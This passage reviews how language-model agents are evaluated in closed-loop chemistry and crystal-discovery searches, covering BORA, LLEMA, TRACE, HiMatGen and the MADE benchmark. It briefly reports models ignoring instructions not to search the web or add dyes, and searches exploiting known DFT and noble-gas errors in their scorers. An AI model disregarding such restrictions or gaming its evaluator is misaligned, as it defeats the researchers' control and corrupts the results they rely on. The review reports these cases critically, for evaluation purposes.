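Luck is less likely to explain a good result in a larger search space. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) studied BORA, a program that switches between Bayesian optimisation and a language model. BORA's main task is to mix ten ingredients so that a light-driven catalyst produces as much hydrogen as possible. The oracle is a statistical model fitted to 1,027 laboratory experiments, and its maximum is 28.37 micromoles per hour.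 The second task is a simulation of pétanque, a game in which players throw balls as close as they can to a small target ball. The simulation has seven settings, such as speed, angle and spin, and a perfect throw scores 100.

The team ran each search 20 times, with 150 experiments per run in batches of ten. They tested five reasoning models from 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The table gives the average best value found. They tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash only as a hybrid on the catalyst task, where it reached 20.7.

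| Task | Model | Hybrid with Bayesian optimisation | Model alone | Bayesian optimisation alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | o4-mini | 20.2 | 19.6 | 11.6 |
| Catalyst | GPT-5 mini | 21.5 | 21.2 | 11.6 |
| Catalyst | GPT-5 | 25.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| Catalyst | o3 | 25.3 | 26.2 | 11.6 |
| Pétanque | o3 | 98.2 | 99.5 | 52.6 |

On the catalyst task, the hybrid was clearly better than the model alone only for GPT-5, where the gap is about 2.7 standard errors. Chance would often produce gaps as large as the other three. When o3 received results after every experiment instead of every ten, it did better alone, averaging 27.0 against 24.9 for the hybrid. o3 alone found the best possible mixture in 15 of 20 runs, the hybrid in two, and Bayesian optimisation in none. The hybrid probably did worse partly because Bayesian optimisation chose mixtures that produced almost no hydrogen for many of its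 experiments.

The team then ran several controls to find out where the models' advantage came from.

A language model might outperform Bayesian optimisation only because its first guesses are good. Cissé and colleagues gave o3 and Bayesian optimisation the same 50 initial experiments, spread widely over the search space. After 100 more, o3 had reached 24.6 and Bayesian optimisation 12.0. Good first guesses therefore don't explain the whole gap, although o3 could still use its knowledge of chemistry in the later experiments.

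On its own, o3 found the best mixture more often when it ran experiments in smaller batches. It succeeded in 9 of 20 runs with batches of ten, 12 with batches of five, 13 with batches of three and 15 with batches of one. This suggests that it was learning from the results, since smaller batches mean more frequent feedback. But the initial phase also varied in length (50, 25, 15 and 30 experiments, respectively), so batch size may not explain all of the improvement.

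**Bad advice.** The team gave the hybrid a list of false hypotheses, such as that dyes help. After 25 experiments, its average was 2.0 with the advice and 10.5 without it. By the end, it had recovered to 20.8, compared with 25.3 without the advice. In one log, o3 stopped using dyes after noting that they had lowered hydrogen production in the first 60 experiments. The recovery is consistent with learning, but the model's own chemical knowledge and the Bayesian optimisation steps could also explain it.

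The models could search the web, and some found the team's own 2020 paper on this catalyst. The team told GPT-5 not to consult the literature, but it followed this instruction throughout in only 10 of 20 runs. Average performance was very similar with and without searches. Similarly, o3 followed an instruction to add no dyes to the end in only two of ten runs. Software should therefore enforce any restriction that must hold, for example by switching off web access.

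Giving GPT-5 the 2020 paper raised its average after 25 experiments from 7.5 to 18.5. The model probably didn't already remember the paper's details, or reading it would have helped less. But the final average fell from 25.1 to 21.8. The paper recommends leaving out salt, and the model mostly took that advice, though later experiments showed that salt is useful.

The Bayesian optimisation was a weak baseline because it had no chemical knowledge and spent its first 50 experiments on random mixtures, most of which produced almost nothing. Cissé and colleagues acknowledge that other settings might improve it. The best mixture contains none of the three dyes or two surfactants (soap-like additives). Running Bayesian optimisation over only the other five ingredients would be a simple way to test how much the models add beyond the rule "leave out dyes and surfactants". This would be equivalent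 to fixing fluorine in the elpasolite test.

The pétanque task is a better control for recall, because the team wrote the simulation and nobody had published its solutions. Models can still use general knowledge of how thrown objects move, but the task shows that they can do so without having seen the answers.

### One answer or several rounds

A common way to measure the value of iteration is to compare a model's first answer with its answers after several rounds. Choung, Kim and colleagues did this in *CatAgent* with 13 language models that proposed two-metal alloys as catalysts. Iterating with a critic that reviewed the proposals between rounds improved the results for most of the models. The best setup found good catalysts at 9.65 times the rate of random choice. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, at most about 10% of the random candidates can have been good.

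The gain from iteration may come from the model learning from scores, from the critic catching mistakes that the model could have caught itself, or simply from having more attempts. Testing whether the model learns from scores would require running the same rounds with shuffled scores, and testing the effect of extra attempts would require a comparison with the same number of independent first answers.

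### Keeping published answers out of the test

Data contamination occurs when a model's training data include the answers to a test. Evaluators usually can't check for it directly, but they have three main remedies, each with a weakness.

Evaluators can test for recall by disguising the inputs. Akke and colleagues used three versions of each prompt: one with full names and chemical descriptions, one that replaced the names with labels but kept the descriptions, and one that removed both. The models often did about as well with labels as with names, which suggests that they relied on the descriptions rather than on what they remembered about the names. The full prompt improved results over the bare one by about as much as one extra batch of data, but the 95% interval ran from −0.21 to 2.58 batches. Names can also mislead a model. When the prompt named the protein TrpB, GPT-5.4 picked too many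 aromatic amino acids, although these were worse on average.

To prevent recall, an evaluation has to disguise the numbers as well as the names. *In-Context Molecular Property Prediction with LLMs* (2026) tested this on properties that the models had memorised. When the prompt named a property, stronger models could recognise it from a few examples even if its values had been inverted and rescaled. They could also recognise it without the name if the values were unchanged. Hiding the name and transforming the values together removed much of the recall, but not all of it. Other evaluations could also check how well their disguise works by testing it on data that the model is known to have memorised. Without this check, a good score on disguised data could still include some recall.

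Evaluators can also test agents on unpublished data, as Wang and colleagues did with their polymer membranes. This is the strongest protection against recall, but only until the data are published.

The third remedy is to test on results that appeared after the training cutoff of every model in the comparison. Edwards and colleagues trained their network on older gene experiments and tested it on experiments from after 2021. This kept the test data out of the network's training, but a language model trained in 2025 could have read about the same experiments. An agent with web access can also look up results that appeared after its training cutoff. In one of Cissé and colleagues' runs, o3 found the catalyst paper in a university's open archive, although the journal's version was behind a paywall.

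### Whether written reasoning shows how the model chose

Reasoning models often write an explanation before each proposal. If the explanation accurately described how the model made its choice, evaluators could read it to tell whether the model was learning, recalling or guessing. The evidence suggests that the explanation is useful for seeing what the model planned but unreliable for judging whether the plan worked.

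Akke and colleagues compared what models wrote in their reasoning with what they chose, using 13,484 reasoning traces. A second language model read each trace and estimated which options the first model believed in. Those estimates correlated at 0.76 with the candidates the model then chose, so the text is clearly related to the decision. But the models mentioned exploring new regions in 92% of traces and still chose candidates close to those already in the prompt. For reasoning models without tools, the strength of the stated intention to explore did not correlate with how unusual the choices were. Akke and colleagues conclude that the intention was sincere but that the models lacked the skill to carry it out. When they removed the history of past candidates from the prompt, the models explored more.

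An agent can also make a correct choice for a wrong reason. In one of Cissé and colleagues' logs, o3 replaced one surfactant with another, PVP, predicting that PVP would stabilise the catalyst. Both surfactants reduce hydrogen production, but PVP reduces it less, so production rose after the swap and seemed to confirm the prediction.

Rothfarb and colleagues counted chemical terms in the explanations from MASTER. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 needed fewer calculations than at minimal effort and mentioned the arrangement of neighbouring atoms around the metal almost ten times as often. More effort could separately produce longer explanations and better choices, so this doesn't show that the chemical argument caused the improvement. The prompt also told the agents to draw on chemical theory, so some of the vocabulary reflects the instructions.

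*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) analysed more than 25,000 runs of research agents in eight areas of science. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of traces and revised a belief after a contradictory result in only 26%. Reading the traces exposed this fault, which the final results would not have revealed. A trace that ignores contradictory data is good evidence of a problem, but one that discusses the data sensibly is weaker evidence that the agent learned from them, because it might have made the same choice without them.

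Changing the input is a more direct test. If the agent attributes its choice to a particular result, the evaluator can alter that result, rerun the step several times and see whether the choice changes. Repeated runs with the original result show how often the choice changes anyway. Chan and Mora Jimenez, for example, altered the input by swapping scores.

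## Tests in which the model writes complete crystal structures

A model that writes complete crystal structures can propose ones that are not in any table, so the evaluator has to calculate the validity, stability and novelty of each. The formula for random choice no longer gives a baseline because the model is not choosing from a finite list. Most of these tests put the language model inside an evolutionary search and compare the results with those of specialised generators.

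### How an evolutionary search uses a language model

A traditional evolutionary search for crystals makes new candidates with fixed operations, such as joining parts of two structures, shifting atoms or swapping one element for another. Gan, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Innate Crystal Structure Generators*, handed this step to a language model. Their system, MatLLMSearch, dates from February 2025 and ran on Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 open-weight model from Meta, with no further training on crystals. It works as follows:

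1. Choose parents. The program draws 200 known stable crystals from a public data set and arranges them in 100 pairs.
2. Propose. Each pair goes into a prompt that asks for five new materials, which may modify or combine the two. The model writes the formula, cell and coordinates of each.
3. Filter. The program drops answers it can't read, structures in which an atom has no neighbour at a plausible bond length, formulas whose charges don't balance, and repeats within the round.
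4. Relax. CHGNet, the 2023 MLIP, relaxes each remaining structure, and the program calculates its energy above the Materials Project hull.
5. Select. The program pools the parents, the offspring and an optional reserve of known crystals. The 200 lowest in energy above the hull become the next parents.

After ten rounds, the team ran DFT on the offspring that CHGNet had placed within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull.

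The model was prompted for 5,000 structures over ten rounds of 100 prompts, but the published rates cover only 1,479, presumably because the filter removed the rest. CHGNet placed 76.8% of the 1,479 within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, and 31.7% of that group were stable according to DFT. That is 24% of the 1,479, or about 7% of the structures requested. The paper's abstract reports the 31.7% alongside a metastable share of 78.4%, which comes from a different run.

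The team made that other run because the search was exploiting a weakness in DFT. Compounds of lanthanides and actinides consistently got low energies, but DFT is unreliable for these elements. More than half of the crystals that DFT rated stable contained them. When the program barred such crystals from becoming parents, the share rated stable fell to 27.0%, but the share that was both stable and free of these elements rose from 14.0% to 24.6%. GPT-5.4 similarly exploited the noble-gas errors in the elpasolite table.

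Gan and colleagues compared MatLLMSearch with CrystalTextLLM, a Llama model that other researchers had trained on crystal files. By the same MLIP's estimates, 81.1% of MatLLMSearch's structures were metastable, against 49.8% of CrystalTextLLM's. But CrystalTextLLM wrote each structure without parents in the prompt or selection between rounds, so the gap measures the effect of the whole loop and doesn't show how much the language model contributed. To measure the model's contribution, the team would have had to replace it in step 2 with a program that swaps elements, and keep everything else the same.

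### Reference structures and copying

Gan and colleagues also varied the reserve of known crystals in step 5.

| Reserve of known crystals | Within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull | Within 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.25% | 37.45% |
| 1,000, chosen at random | 80.97% | 58.56% |
| 3,500, with band gaps closest to 3 eV | 76.81% | 56.52% |

A reserve crystal with a lower energy than the current parents becomes a parent in the next prompt, so the model writes variations on a more stable crystal. The ten-point gain is good evidence that offspring inherit much of their parents' stability, but it does not show better design, because a program that returned its parents unchanged would score close to 100% in this table.

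Other results suggest that the model made small changes to the structures it was given. Gan and colleagues acknowledge that it often relied on known stable structures and simple element swaps. A separate search for structures of Na3AlCl6 started from 820 known crystals with the same 3:1:6 proportions. DFT placed its best result 0.024 eV per atom above the hull, compared with 0.142 for the only Na3AlCl6 entry in the Materials Project. That is a useful find, but the team notes that the predicted structures resembled the references. A program that put sodium, aluminium and chlorine into the 820 frameworks might also have found it.

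The team's novelty scores don't show how much the model copied, because they measure the distance to the nearest crystal in the reserve. A small reserve almost guarantees high novelty scores, and a crystal that Llama memorized from elsewhere counts as new.

Another experiment varied the number of parent structures in each prompt and the number of offspring generated from it. The last column gives the product of the two rates, which is an estimate of the share of structures that were both unique and metastable.

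| Parents | Offspring | Unique | Metastable | Both (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 56.5% | 79.8% | 45% |
| 2 | 5 | 72.3% | 76.8% | 56% |
| 5 | 5 | 92.7% | 72.3% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 95.5% | 68.3% | 65% |

With a single parent, the model had the highest metastable share but also produced the most repeated structures. Ranking these settings by metastable share alone would put the least productive one first.

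### Newer models in the same loop

In December 2025, Song, Lu and colleagues ran nearly the same search with six newer models, as one of eight research projects in a broader benchmark (*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*). They again used 100 pairs of parents, five offspring per prompt and CHGNet. They drew the first parents from 5,000 known stable crystals, and later parents only from the previous parents and offspring. They describe three thresholds (0.1, 0.03 and zero) but report results only for 0.1 and zero. The final column below is the SUN rate divided by the stable share.

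| Model | Within 0.1 eV per atom | Below the hull | SUN rate | Stable structures that were unique and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.3% | 63.2% | 55.3% | 87% |
| Grok-4 | 87.1% | 60.3% | 49.8% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.9% | 61.2% | 48.3% | 79% |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.6% | 50.1% | 46.2% | 92% |
| GPT-5 chat | 64.4% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.7% | 50.2% | 39.0% | 78% |
| DiffCSP | – | 5.1% | 3.3% | 66% |
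| CDVAE | 28.8% | – | – | – |

All six language models ran in the same loop, so the table is a reasonable comparison between them. GPT-5 came first on SUN. It beat GPT-5 chat, the version without reasoning, by 24 points on metastability but only 11 on SUN. GPT-5 chat produced fewer stable crystals, but nearly all of them were new. Song and colleagues note that the limit of 8,000 tokens per answer may have held back models with long reasoning, such as DeepSeek-R1. All six models now have successors, so the figures describe the models available in 2025.

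The comparison with CDVAE and DiffCSP, the two diffusion-based generators, is much weaker. Song and colleagues conclude that the best reasoning models outperform many state-of-the-art diffusion models, but several things other than the models differ:

- CDVAE's 28.8% is identical to the figure in Gan and colleagues' table, which came from a different MLIP, M3GNet. CHGNet scored the language models.
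- The language models all have 100% "composition validity", against 86.7% for CDVAE. For the language models, the test only requires a positive count of each element and no more than ten elements. CDVAE's figure comes from a charge-balance test, which Llama's structures passed only 79.4% of the time in MatLLMSearch.
- The generators wrote each crystal once. The language models saw two good crystals in every prompt and had the benefit of selection by energy.

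Song and colleagues' SUN rate of 55% is also far higher than the 0.9% that PLaID++ reached in LeMat-GenBench, probably mostly because the two tests measure SUN differently. By Betala and colleagues' measure, only 2.2% of materials that chemists have already made count as stable. Song and colleagues use one older MLIP, whose energies were too low on average when Schlesinger and colleagues checked them, and search for matches among about 106,000 crystals instead of 5 million.

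### Fourteen tasks with several targets

Searches rarely aim for stability alone. LLEMA (Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) has 14 tasks that each combine several requirements. For example, a wide-bandgap semiconductor needs a band gap of at least 2.5 eV and a formation energy of −1.0 eV per atom or lower. A solid-state electrolyte, which carries ions inside a battery, needs a band gap of at least 2.0 eV, the same limit on formation energy, and at least one of six light metals.

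The search method, also called LLEMA, gives the language model the requirements, some rules of chemistry (such as replacing an element with another from the same column of the periodic table) and examples of earlier successes and failures. The model returns complete structures. The oracle looks up each material's properties in databases such as the Materials Project and uses machine-learning models to predict anything not listed. The program maintains five separate populations, called islands, to keep the search from settling on one family of materials.

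The main score is the hit rate, the share of candidates that meet every requirement. A second score, the stability rate, counts hits that also lie within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. Neither measures novelty, so a model can score by recalling a known material. Abhyankar and colleagues measured recall separately on four tasks, with the requirements relaxed by 20%.

| Version | Hit rate | Stability rate | Already in the Materials Project |
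|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 4.4% | 1.8% | 95.3% |
| With a record of earlier results | 15.1% | 20.1% | 58.3% |
| With islands, mutation and crossover | 29.8% | 21.5% | 25.3% |
| Full LLEMA, with chemical rules | 30.2% | 27.6% | 16.6% |

On its own, the language model almost always named a known material, and usually one that missed the targets. The evolutionary search accounts for most of the improvement. The chemical rules barely changed the hit rate, but they raised stability and reduced recall. The stability rate of 20.1% can't exceed the hit rate of 15.1% if only hits count as stable, so one of these figures must be wrong or use a different definition.

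LLEMA beat the specialised generators on most tasks. To make up for the generators' lack of feedback, Abhyankar and colleagues let them produce 1,500 candidates, about ten times as many as LLEMA. But a hit rate is a percentage, so extra samples make it more precise without raising it. A generator can still produce more hits in total. On the semiconductor task, MatterGen's hit rate of 6.6% over 1,500 samples gives about 98 hits. In one later run, LLEMA scored 52% over 150 candidates, which gives 78. The agent's higher hit rate is a large advantage if each evaluation is a DFT calculation, but not if evaluation takes little compute.

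### The re-run of the 14 tasks

Zhou and colleagues ran LLEMA again in August 2026 to compare it with TRACE, their own method. They used two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-14B and Mistral Small 3.2, with five runs per task and about 150 evaluated candidates per run. They copied the generators' results from the original benchmark and warn that the budgets are not matched, because the generators' 1,500 samples are counted when generated and the language models' 150 candidates when evaluated. A language model's failures before evaluation therefore don't count against its hit rate. This probably doesn't explain the generators' low scores, since 77% to 82% of LLEMA's attempts reached evaluation in longer runs on four tasks.

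The re-run is also a rare check on whether such results repeat. Both groups ran LLEMA with Mistral Small 3.2, but Zhou and colleagues used a compressed version.

| Task | MatterGen | LLEMA, original | LLEMA, re-run | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-bandgap semiconductors | 6.6% | 17.1% | 52.0% | 36.6% |
| Solid-state electrolytes | 5.3% | 31.8% | 32.0% | 60.1% |
| Transparent conductors | 9.4% | 43.9% | 21.6% | 27.7% |
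| Hard, stiff ceramics | 8.2% | 27.9% | 52.3% | 57.4% |
| Low-density structures | 0.3% | 1.5% | 16.6% | 19.1% |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 7.3% | 22.8% | 25.4% | 28.7% |

The two LLEMA runs have similar averages but differ on individual tasks. The semiconductor result tripled from one run to the other, and the transparent conductor result halved. These shifts are larger than most of the gaps between LLEMA and TRACE, so a single task is weak evidence of which method is better, and the averages are more reliable. TRACE led LLEMA on 10 of 14 tasks with Mistral and on 12 with Qwen, where the average rose from 18.1% to 26.0%. Fewer than half of TRACE's hits were within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull with either model.

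LLEMA records which candidates did well, while TRACE also records each edit and the change in properties that followed. If replacing boron with aluminium has widened the band gap before, TRACE ranks that swap highly for a candidate whose gap is too small. Half of its attempts are such edits, and the other half are new proposals from the language model. The edits only swap elements from the same column of the periodic table and leave the cell and atomic positions unchanged, so every new structure comes from the language model.

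Zhou and colleagues tested the parts of TRACE on the electrolyte task with Qwen. Full TRACE had a hit rate of 50.2%, compared with 37.3% when the search remembered only candidates. The standard deviations over five runs were about 15 points, so this gap is about 1.4 standard errors. A version that picked its element swaps at random reached 32.9%. When every attempt after the starting pool was a ranked swap, the hit rate was 27.7%, compared with 32.4% when every attempt came from the language model. On this task, a program that swaps elements did nearly as well as the language model, and an even mix of the two did better than either.

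### One hundred agents against one

In *Scaling LLM Agents for Materials Design through Hierarchical Collective Reasoning*, Choi and Jung (2026) tested whether many agents working together find more crystals than one stronger agent. Their system, HiMatGen, runs 100 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The copies act as specialists in ten fields, such as thermodynamics, synthesis and defects, and debate in groups of five. One representative per field can build structures, search databases and run a machine-learning interatomic potential. The representatives exchange results and send questions back to their groups, which propose corrections and alternatives.

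The test in September 2026 covered six chemical systems: Li–Ge–S, Li–P–S, Li–Ti–O, Cs–Sn–Br, Al–Cu–Mg and Al–Li–V. In each system, every method started from known structures and could propose any crystal made of that system's three elements. Choi and Jung counted a crystal as a find if it was unique, matched nothing in the Materials Project or the starting structures, and lay within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull after relaxation. They call this a SUN count, although it includes metastable crystals.

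| Method | Model | Candidates per system | SUN structures per system | Share of candidates | Minutes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiMatGen, 100 agents | GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.67 | 8.00 | 22% | 93 |
| Single agent | GPT-6 Astra | 19.00 | 4.83 | 25% | 72 |
| Single agent | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.33 | 4.17 | 78% | 69 |
| Single agent | GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.50 | 2.50 | 71% | 5 |
| 100 independent proposals, finished by one agent | GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.83 | 1.67 | 44% | 22 |

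HiMatGen found 1.66 times as many structures as Astra but proposed 1.9 times as many, so Astra's proposals were slightly more likely to succeed. The two smaller single agents had far higher success rates than either, but each proposed only a handful of crystals. The test did not fix the number of proposals, so methods that submitted more had more chances to score. Ranking by success rate instead of by total successes would favour agents that submit few proposals. Neither measure shows which method would do best with the same number of DFT calculations, such as 20.

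The methods also differed in effort. HiMatGen's full run on Al–Cu–Mg used 43 million tokens, and a single agent almost certainly used far fewer. Because HiMatGen ran longer and read far more, the fairest comparison would be with the pooled results of several independent Astra runs. Two runs would produce up to 9.67 structures per system before duplicates are removed, more than HiMatGen's 8.00. The overlap between runs is unknown, because Choi and Jung ran each method only once per system.

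The results for each chemical system come from single runs, so they could easily change if the tests were repeated. HiMatGen found 48 structures in total and Astra found 29, but 17 of HiMatGen's came from Al–Cu–Mg. In Cs–Sn–Br, Astra and Sol each found five and HiMatGen found three.

More agents generally helped. The average count was 3.33 with 10 agents, 6.33 with 50, 8.00 with 100 and 8.33 with 200. With ten copies of Terra, HiMatGen was behind a single Astra.

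Choi and Jung also set three design tasks with several targets. The table counts SUN structures that met every target.

| Task | HiMatGen | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light but stiff (bulk modulus of at least 80 GPa, density of at most 3.0 g/cm³) | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Lead-free halide with a band gap of 1.5–2.5 eV | 17 | 8 | 7 |
| Dielectric constant of at least 20 and a band gap of at least 3.0 eV | 6 | 7 | 0 |

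Astra won two of the three comparisons, the last by only one structure. HiMatGen's 17 halides cover eight compositions. The model that predicted the band gap takes only the composition as input, so if one halide structure passed the band-gap test, every other structure with the same formula passed too.

The agents compared best with specialised generators on narrow targets. MatterGen and Chemeleon 2 each generated 1,000 structures per task. On the stiffness task, 774 distinct structures from MatterGen and 899 from Chemeleon 2 passed the stability and novelty tests, compared with four from HiMatGen. But on the halide task, MatterGen met all the requirements only once and Chemeleon 2 never did. On the dielectric task, MatterGen had eight successes, more than HiMatGen or Astra, but it generated far more structures. MatterGen's pass rate also depends heavily on the benchmark, as only about 16%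 of its structures passed comparable tests in Betala and colleagues' benchmark.

### Random enumeration and ion exchange

Chemists have long looked for new compounds by putting different elements into known structures. A program can do this without a language model, which makes it an alternative to a language model that mostly varies known crystals. Szymanski and Bartel (2025), in *Establishing baselines for generative discovery of inorganic crystals*, tested two versions of this method.

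Random enumeration picks one of 1,783 known structure types and three to five elements at random, tries every way of assigning the elements to the sites, and keeps the arrangements whose charges balance. For example, manganese, iron and sulphur can be assigned to the sites of the spinel structure in six ways, but only Mn2FeS4 and Fe2MnS4 have balanced charges.

Ion exchange starts from a stable compound and replaces one or more of its elements with chemically similar ones. A statistical model fitted to the main database of known inorganic crystals estimates how likely each replacement is to preserve the structure. For example, the program can start from CaTiO3 and propose SrTiO3, SrZrO3 or SrTiS3.

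For each of six methods, the team collected 500 materials that were not in the Materials Project and calculated their energies with DFT. The methods were random enumeration, ion exchange and four generators: CrystaLLM (a language model trained only on crystal files), FTCP, CDVAE and MatterGen. Half of the materials from random enumeration lay more than 0.409 eV per atom above the hull, and only seven of the 500 (1.4%) were stable. Ion exchange was better than the generators at producing new stable materials, though many of its proposals closely resembled known compounds. The generators were better at producing new structural frameworks and, with enough training data, at targeting a specific band gap or stiffness.

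Szymanski and Bartel then passed each method's proposals through CHGNet and kept those it predicted to be stable, which substantially raised every method's success rate. MatLLMSearch, LLEMA, TRACE and HiMatGen all use a machine-learning model or database to score candidates and steer the search, but most of the generators they were compared with had no such step. Some of the language models' advantage may therefore come from the scoring. A fairer comparison would be with ion exchange using the same scorer and the same number of evaluations, but none of the four studies included one.

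Even that comparison would need a careful novelty test, because generators that produce more stable crystals tend to produce less novel ones. Betala and colleagues found this pattern across the 12 generators in LeMat-GenBench, where the more stable crystals were also less varied on average, and no generator led on every measure. PLaID++, for example, placed 74% of its structures within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, but only 24% were novel, compared with 70% of MatterGen's.

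Results for element swapping can depend heavily on the reference set. Szymanski and Bartel checked novelty against the Materials Project, which has about 200,000 entries, and ion exchange came out ahead. In LeMat-GenBench, which has 5 million reference crystals, the element-swapping baseline had a SUN rate of zero. Large databases probably contain most of the easy swaps, because their builders created many entries that way. If GPT-5's crystals in Song and colleagues' test were mostly swaps like those Gan and colleagues saw from Llama, its 55% SUN rate would also fall against the larger set.

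## Closed-loop benchmarks with a fixed number of evaluations

The systems in Choi and Jung's test were hard to rank because each submitted a different number of crystals. MADE, the set of simulated discovery campaigns from Malik and colleagues, removes this difference by giving every method 50 oracle queries per search. It also starts every method with the same known materials.

### One MADE episode

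An episode is one search through the possible crystals of a few chosen elements, such as aluminium, lithium and vanadium. It runs as follows:

1. The program loads the Materials Project crystals made of those elements, up to 20 atoms per unit cell.
2. The oracle, an MLIP called Orb-v3, calculates their energies, and the program builds a convex hull from them.
3. The search method proposes one crystal, using every energy it has seen so far.
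4. The oracle relaxes that crystal and returns its formation energy.
5. The program adds the crystal to the known materials and rebuilds the hull.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the search has used its 50 queries.

A proposal counts as a find if it lies within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull and matches neither a starting material nor an earlier proposal. The formal objective uses the final hull, so a very stable crystal found late can disqualify an earlier find.

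The main experiment covers 30 randomly chosen systems of metallic elements, ten each with three, four and five elements. Each method runs five episodes per system, for a total of 7,500 oracle queries.

MADE counts the different qualifying crystals a search finds. Demir and colleagues instead measured how soon a search reached the top entry in a list, and a method could do well on that measure by homing in on one region. A chemist looking for new compounds wants many candidates, because each composition has its own lowest-energy structure and some syntheses will fail. MADE therefore gives no credit for returning to an earlier find, as Ara, the agent in the covalent-framework test, did for most of its run. One weakness of the count is that a crystal 0.09 eV per atom above the hull scores the same as one well below it.

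### Swapping one part at a time

Most of the search methods in MADE have four parts. A planner picks a composition, a generator suggests structures for it, a filter removes impossible or repeated ones, and a selector picks the structure that goes to the oracle. An experimenter can replace one part and keep the rest.

In the table, the acceleration and enhancement factors are relative to the first row. The success rate is the share of the 50 queries that were finds. Chemeleon is the diffusion model mentioned earlier, and the language model is OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which newer models have since outperformed.

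| Planner | Generator | Selector | Acceleration | Enhancement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 12% |
| Language model | Random | Random | 1.2 | 1.5 | 12% |
| Random | Chemeleon | Random | 1.7 | 1.7 | 19% |
| Language model | Chemeleon | Random | 3.9 | 3.3 | 26% |
| None | Chemeleon | MLIP ranking | 6.4 | 5.3 | 39% |
| Agent that runs the whole search | – | – | 5.4 | 6.0 | 40% |

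The third and fourth rows give the cleanest measure of what a language model contributes, because only the planner differs. Letting GPT-5.1 choose the compositions raised the acceleration factor from 1.7 to 3.9, and from 1.8 to 3.0 with another generator, OMatG. With randomly placed atoms, the planner barely increased the number of finds, so a good choice of formula helps little if the structures are bad.

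The surrogate-ranking pipeline had the best acceleration factor. It uses no language model and ranks Chemeleon's structures with an older MLIP, MACE-MP-0. The agent had a slightly lower acceleration factor and the highest enhancement factor. Both gaps are less than 1.5 standard errors if we treat the results as independent, and the success rates are almost identical, so I would call this a tie.

It is harder to tell what the agent adds beyond the ranking, because the pipelines with a planner test only one of every 32 structures they generate, chosen at random. The comparison lacks a pipeline that combines the language-model planner with Chemeleon and MLIP selection. If that fixed pipeline matched the agent, the agent's freedom to choose tools would not be improving its results.

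The enhancement factors also look larger than the difference in finds. The agent's success rate is 3.3 times that of random search, but its enhancement factor is 6.0, probably because the enhancement factor averages the ratios from separate systems. Suppose the baseline makes ten finds in one system and one in another, and a second method makes eight and three. Both make 11 finds in total, but the second method's ratios to the baseline average 1.9. This averaging probably also explains how the language-model planner with random structures got an enhancement factor of 1.5 without making more finds.

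The agent and the ranking pipeline each made about 20 finds per episode. On average, the agent's finds covered 10.6 formulas and 10.4 space groups, while the pipeline's covered 19 formulas and 3.3 space groups. The pipeline may well be preferable for finding new compounds, and the agent for finding new structures.

The agent showed little sign of making discoveries faster as results came in. Its success rate and the area under its discovery curve were both 0.40, and the two are equal when a search makes discoveries at a steady rate. Learning should lower the area relative to the success rate, because more of the discoveries would come late. Running out of easy discoveries would have the opposite effect, so the two effects may have cancelled out.

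### More elements, a stricter threshold and other chemistry

A cell of up to 20 atoms has 1,770 possible compositions in a three-element system and 53,129 in a five-element system, so 50 queries cover about 3% of the first set and 0.1% of the second. Malik and colleagues found that planning with a language model gave a larger advantage over the baselines as systems grew from three to five elements. In the larger systems, the language-model planner paired with random structures overtook Chemeleon paired with random compositions.

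Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.01 eV per atom hurt the MLIP ranking most, while the methods with a planner kept much of their advantage. MACE-MP-0's average error is tolerable at 0.1 eV per atom but is several times larger than 0.01. The paper suggests that the stricter threshold affects language models less because they use information beyond the surrogate's scores. That may be right, but the test doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the surrogate's errors didn't affect the planner pipelines because they never used it.

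The results also depend on the chemistry. Malik and colleagues repeated the test on ten systems each of chalcogenides (here, compounds of sulphur, selenium or tellurium), halides (here, compounds of chlorine or bromine) and oxides. The table gives the success rates.

| Family | All random | Language-model planner, random structures | Chemeleon with MLIP ranking | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metals | 12% | 12% | 39% | 40% |
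| Chalcogenides | 13% | 2% | 41% | 49% |
| Halides | 39% | 39% | 68% | 82% |
| Oxides | 5% | 3% | 50% | 40% |

The agent was clearly ahead on halides, and the ranking pipeline was probably ahead on oxides. The paper concludes that adaptive planning improved on the random baseline in every new family, but on chalcogenides the planner with random structures made about a sixth as many finds as random search. Perhaps it chose formulas close to strongly bound known compounds, where the hull is low and a random arrangement of atoms is unlikely to get near it.

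For halides, random search succeeds 39% of the time, so no method can have an enhancement factor much above 2.6. The agent's factor was 2.3, its lowest in any family, even though its success rate was its highest. The high pass rate for random arrangements of atoms also suggests that a threshold of 0.1 eV per atom is too generous for these systems.

### Removing the agent's tools

By default, the agent can call Chemeleon and score candidates with MACE-MP-0. It takes up to ten steps per query and sees its last 20 results. Malik and colleagues changed these settings one at a time on the metal systems, then changed the language model.

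| Version of the agent | Acceleration | Enhancement | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, default settings | 5.4 | 6.0 | 40% |
| At most 5 steps per query | 5.4 | 6.1 | 40% |
| At most 20 steps per query | 5.9 | 6.0 | 40% |
| Only the last 5 results | 5.2 | 6.0 | 40% |
| No structural information | 5.0 | 6.5 | 41% |
| No crystal generator | 5.1 | 4.9 | 32% |
| No MLIP scorer | 6.6 | 6.8 | 46% |
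| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.9 | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.6 | 4.1 | 27% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 26% |

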